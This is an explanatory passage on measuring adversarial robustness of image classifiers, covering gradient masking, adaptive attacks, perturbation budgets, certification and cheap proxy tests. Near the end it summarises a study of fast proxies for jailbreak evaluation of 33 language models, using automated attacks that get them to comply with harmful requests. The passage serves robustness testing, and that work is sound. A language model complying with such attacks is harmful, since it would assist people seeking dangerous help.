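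Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, retrained the model on CIFAR-10 and made one change to PGD, multiplying the model's scores by 10 before computing the loss. This scaling affects only the search for a perturbation, since it does not change which class has the highest score.

| Training method | PGD-20, as published | PGD-20, scores multiplied by 10 |
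|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 46.73% | 52.61% |
| GAIRAT | 53.76% | 43.89% |

GAIRAT leads by 7 points under ordinary PGD but trails by almost 3 points when each model is tested against the version of the attack that lowers its accuracy most.

In Croce and Hein's example the scores were too large, and dividing them restored the gradient. Here multiplying them helps, and the gradient formula above suggests why. If a model's scores are close together, all the wrong classes have similar probabilities, and the gradient moves the image towards all of them at once. Multiplying the scores directs it mainly towards the highest-scoring wrong class. Hitaj and colleagues describe the effect more generally, as restoring the flow of gradients to the image.

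In their data-quality paper, Dong and colleagues tested GAIRAT with a wider range of attacks, on a smaller network.

| Attack | Ordinary PGD training | GAIRAT |
|---|---|---|
| PGD-10 | 52.07% | 59.51% |
| PGD-1000 | 51.04% | 59.33% |
| Square | 56.19% | 41.98% |
| AutoAttack | 48.12% | 32.34% |

Running the gradient attack for a hundred times as many steps lowered GAIRAT's accuracy by only 0.2 points, so someone who checked the result this way would have been falsely reassured. Square, which uses no gradients, found far more errors than 1,000 gradient steps did. On the ordinary model it found fewer, as expected of an attack with less information. When a gradient-free attack finds more errors than a long gradient attack, the gradients are probably misleading.

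### Step three: attacks designed for the defence

AutoAttack uses the same settings for every model, whereas an evaluator adapting an attack studies how a particular defence works and looks for what might be blocking the search. The score multiplier is a simple example, which Hitaj and colleagues chose by trying values between 0.01 and 100. The same multiplier of 10 weakened PGD against the ordinary model, so there was no reason to include it in a standard attack. Carlini's one-line correction to the gradient in Sabre is another example.

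Defences that use randomness need a different adaptation. If the model adds new noise each time it runs, one gradient may reflect the noise more than the image. Croce and Hein therefore averaged 20 gradients at every step. They also modified Square to accept a change only if it helped on average over 20 runs. They left out FAB because it stops right at the class boundary, where a little noise can make the model classify the image correctly again. One defence's accuracy fell from a reported 52.8% to 26.3% under this version of AutoAttack.

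An attacker can always try another way of adapting an attack, so a failed attack may mean that the defence is sound or that the attacker has not found the right change. How strongly the failure supports the defence therefore depends on how much effort went into the attack and whether the attackers had a stake in the defence. Outside researchers found the weaknesses in both GAIRAT and Sabre.

### Other budgets and other kinds of change

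Robustness at one perturbation budget does not reliably predict robustness at another. Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to test a randomised CIFAR-10 model that had about 91% clean accuracy. Its accuracy under attack was 47.97% at a budget of 4/255 and 9.92% at 8/255, so doubling the budget cut the ratio of adversarial to clean accuracy from 0.53 to 0.11. Testing at several budgets shows how quickly accuracy falls as the budget grows.

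A budget per pixel value is also only one way to limit an attacker. A common alternative, the L2 budget, limits the overall length of the perturbation, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Rice and colleagues used an L2 budget of 128/255, or about 0.5, on CIFAR-10. An attack that changes all 3,072 values by 8/255 produces a perturbation of length

$$\frac{8}{255}\times\sqrt{3072} \approx 1.74$$

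This is about three and a half times the L2 budget. But an attacker can change one value by half its range under the L2 budget, and not under the per-pixel budget. Neither set of perturbations contains the other, so ratios measured under the two limits are not comparable.

Mehouachi and Jabari found that, in single-step training, networks trained with L2 perturbations did not collapse but had limited robustness to per-pixel attacks. Rotating or shifting a picture falls outside both the L2 and per-pixel limits, because it can change nearly every pixel by a large amount while leaving the content obvious to a person. Anyone who expects such changes has to test for them separately.

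### What certification offers instead

An attack proves that a model fails on an image when it finds a perturbation that fools the model. A failed attack doesn't prove that the model is robust, because a better attack might succeed. Certification instead proves mathematically that no perturbation within the budget can change the model's answer.

One method, interval bound propagation, tracks the range of values that each part of the network could take. For a unit with weights w and bias b, if every input can move by up to ε, the output must lie in

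$$w\cdot x + b \;\pm\; \varepsilon \sum_j |w_j|$$

A unit with inputs of 0.5 and 0.3, weights of 2 and −1 and no bias outputs 0.7 without an attack. With an attack budget of 0.1 per input, its output must lie between 0.4 and 1.0. The method passes these ranges on to the next layer and repeats the calculation. If the lowest possible score for the correct class is above the highest possible score for every other class, the image is certified.

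The ranges are usually wider than necessary, because the calculation treats the inputs to each layer as if they could all reach their worst values together. Failure to certify an image therefore does not mean that an attack exists. Exact methods avoid this by solving the problem with logic or integer-programming software, but Rice and colleagues note that certification does not always scale to large networks. With any sound method, on the same images and at the same budget,

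$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{accuracy under attack}$$

When certified accuracy and accuracy under attack are close, they confine the true robust accuracy to a narrow range. Croce and Hein tested an MNIST model trained for certification. Its accuracy was 98.38% on clean images and 96.38% under its developers' own attack. AutoAttack reduced this to 93.96%, and the certified accuracy was 93.32%. Robust accuracy therefore lies within a range of 0.64 points, or 64 of the 10,000 test images, and the worst-case ratio is between 0.949 and 0.955.

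Such a narrow range is harder to achieve for photographs. Croce and Hein wrote in 2020 that certified defences could not yet compete with the measured robustness of adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at large budgets. A certificate also covers only the budget and type of perturbation it was calculated for.

### When a cheaper test is enough

How much of this to do depends on the decision that the result has to support.

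| Decision | Reasonable test | Main remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| When to stop, or which checkpoint to keep | PGD-10 on 1,000 held-out images after each epoch | Keeping a model whose gradients mislead PGD |
| Which of many runs to drop | The same PGD attack on the same held-out images | A method that happens to suit that attack |
| Which of the leading methods is best | AutoAttack on the full test set, with several seeds | Differences specific to one dataset |
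| What robustness level to report | AutoAttack and adapted attacks at several budgets | A stronger attack that nobody has tried |
| Whether to promise a minimum level | Certification | A guarantee too low to be useful |

Choosing a checkpoint is the easiest case, because only the order of the checkpoints matters. If every measurement were 5 points too high, the choice would be the same. Ranking different methods is harder, since the error may vary between methods.

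In Pan and Yao's CIFAR-10 results, the rank correlation between PGD-10 and AutoAttack accuracy across 21 methods is 0.90. PGD-10 takes little compute and correctly separates most strong methods from most weak ones, but the high correlation does not limit the error for any single method. PGD training with averaged weights is the most robust method under AutoAttack but only seventh under PGD-10. SSAT and ELLE score above 50% under PGD-10, in the middle or lower part of that ranking, and their AutoAttack accuracy is 14 and 18 points lower.

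The precision of the measured accuracy also depends on the number of test images. At 50% accuracy, the standard error is 1.6 points with 1,000 images, more than twice the gap between NuAT and FGSM-UAP under AutoAttack. With the full test set of 10,000 images, it is 0.5 points.

*Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation* is the most systematic test of fast substitutes for a full evaluation. It covers 33 open language models and measures how often attacks get them to comply with harmful requests. The full evaluation combines six automated attacks and makes 727 attempts per request, which takes about 29 minutes on one graphics processor. The fast tests take one to five seconds and include sending the request unaltered and running a gradient attack on the model's numerical representation of the text.

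Using roughly a thousandth of the full ensemble's computation, one test reached a linear correlation of 0.87 with the ensemble's results, and another reached a rank correlation of 0.94. Unaltered requests gave the best ranking across model families, but they rarely succeeded more than 5% of the time except on very weak models. A model that complies with 2% of them may comply far more often under the full ensemble. Unaltered requests can therefore help someone choose between two models, but their success rate is a poor estimate of how often a determined attacker would succeed. The gradient attack gave a better estimate. Ranking models with unaltered requests worked best with at least 50 prompts, because a robust model often shows no failures on fewer.

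These correlations are across models that range from nearly defenceless to hardened against attack. Checkpoints within a single training run differ much less, so a test that separates the 33 models may be too noisy to separate two neighbouring epochs. The study also followed one model through fine-tuning, with encouraging results, but most of those runs used circuit breakers, a different kind of safety training. Only three trained the model against a gradient attack like the one among the low-compute tests.

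In adversarial training of image classifiers, the ratio is measured with the same attack that the model is learning to resist, so it can rise while robustness falls. This happens in a catastrophic collapse and, more slowly, in robust overfitting. A measure can therefore rank finished models well and still move in the wrong direction while any one of them is being trained. To find out whether the ratio is a good proxy during training, researchers would have to save checkpoints throughout many runs, including some that collapse, and compare the ratio at each checkpoint with accuracy under AutoAttack on new images.
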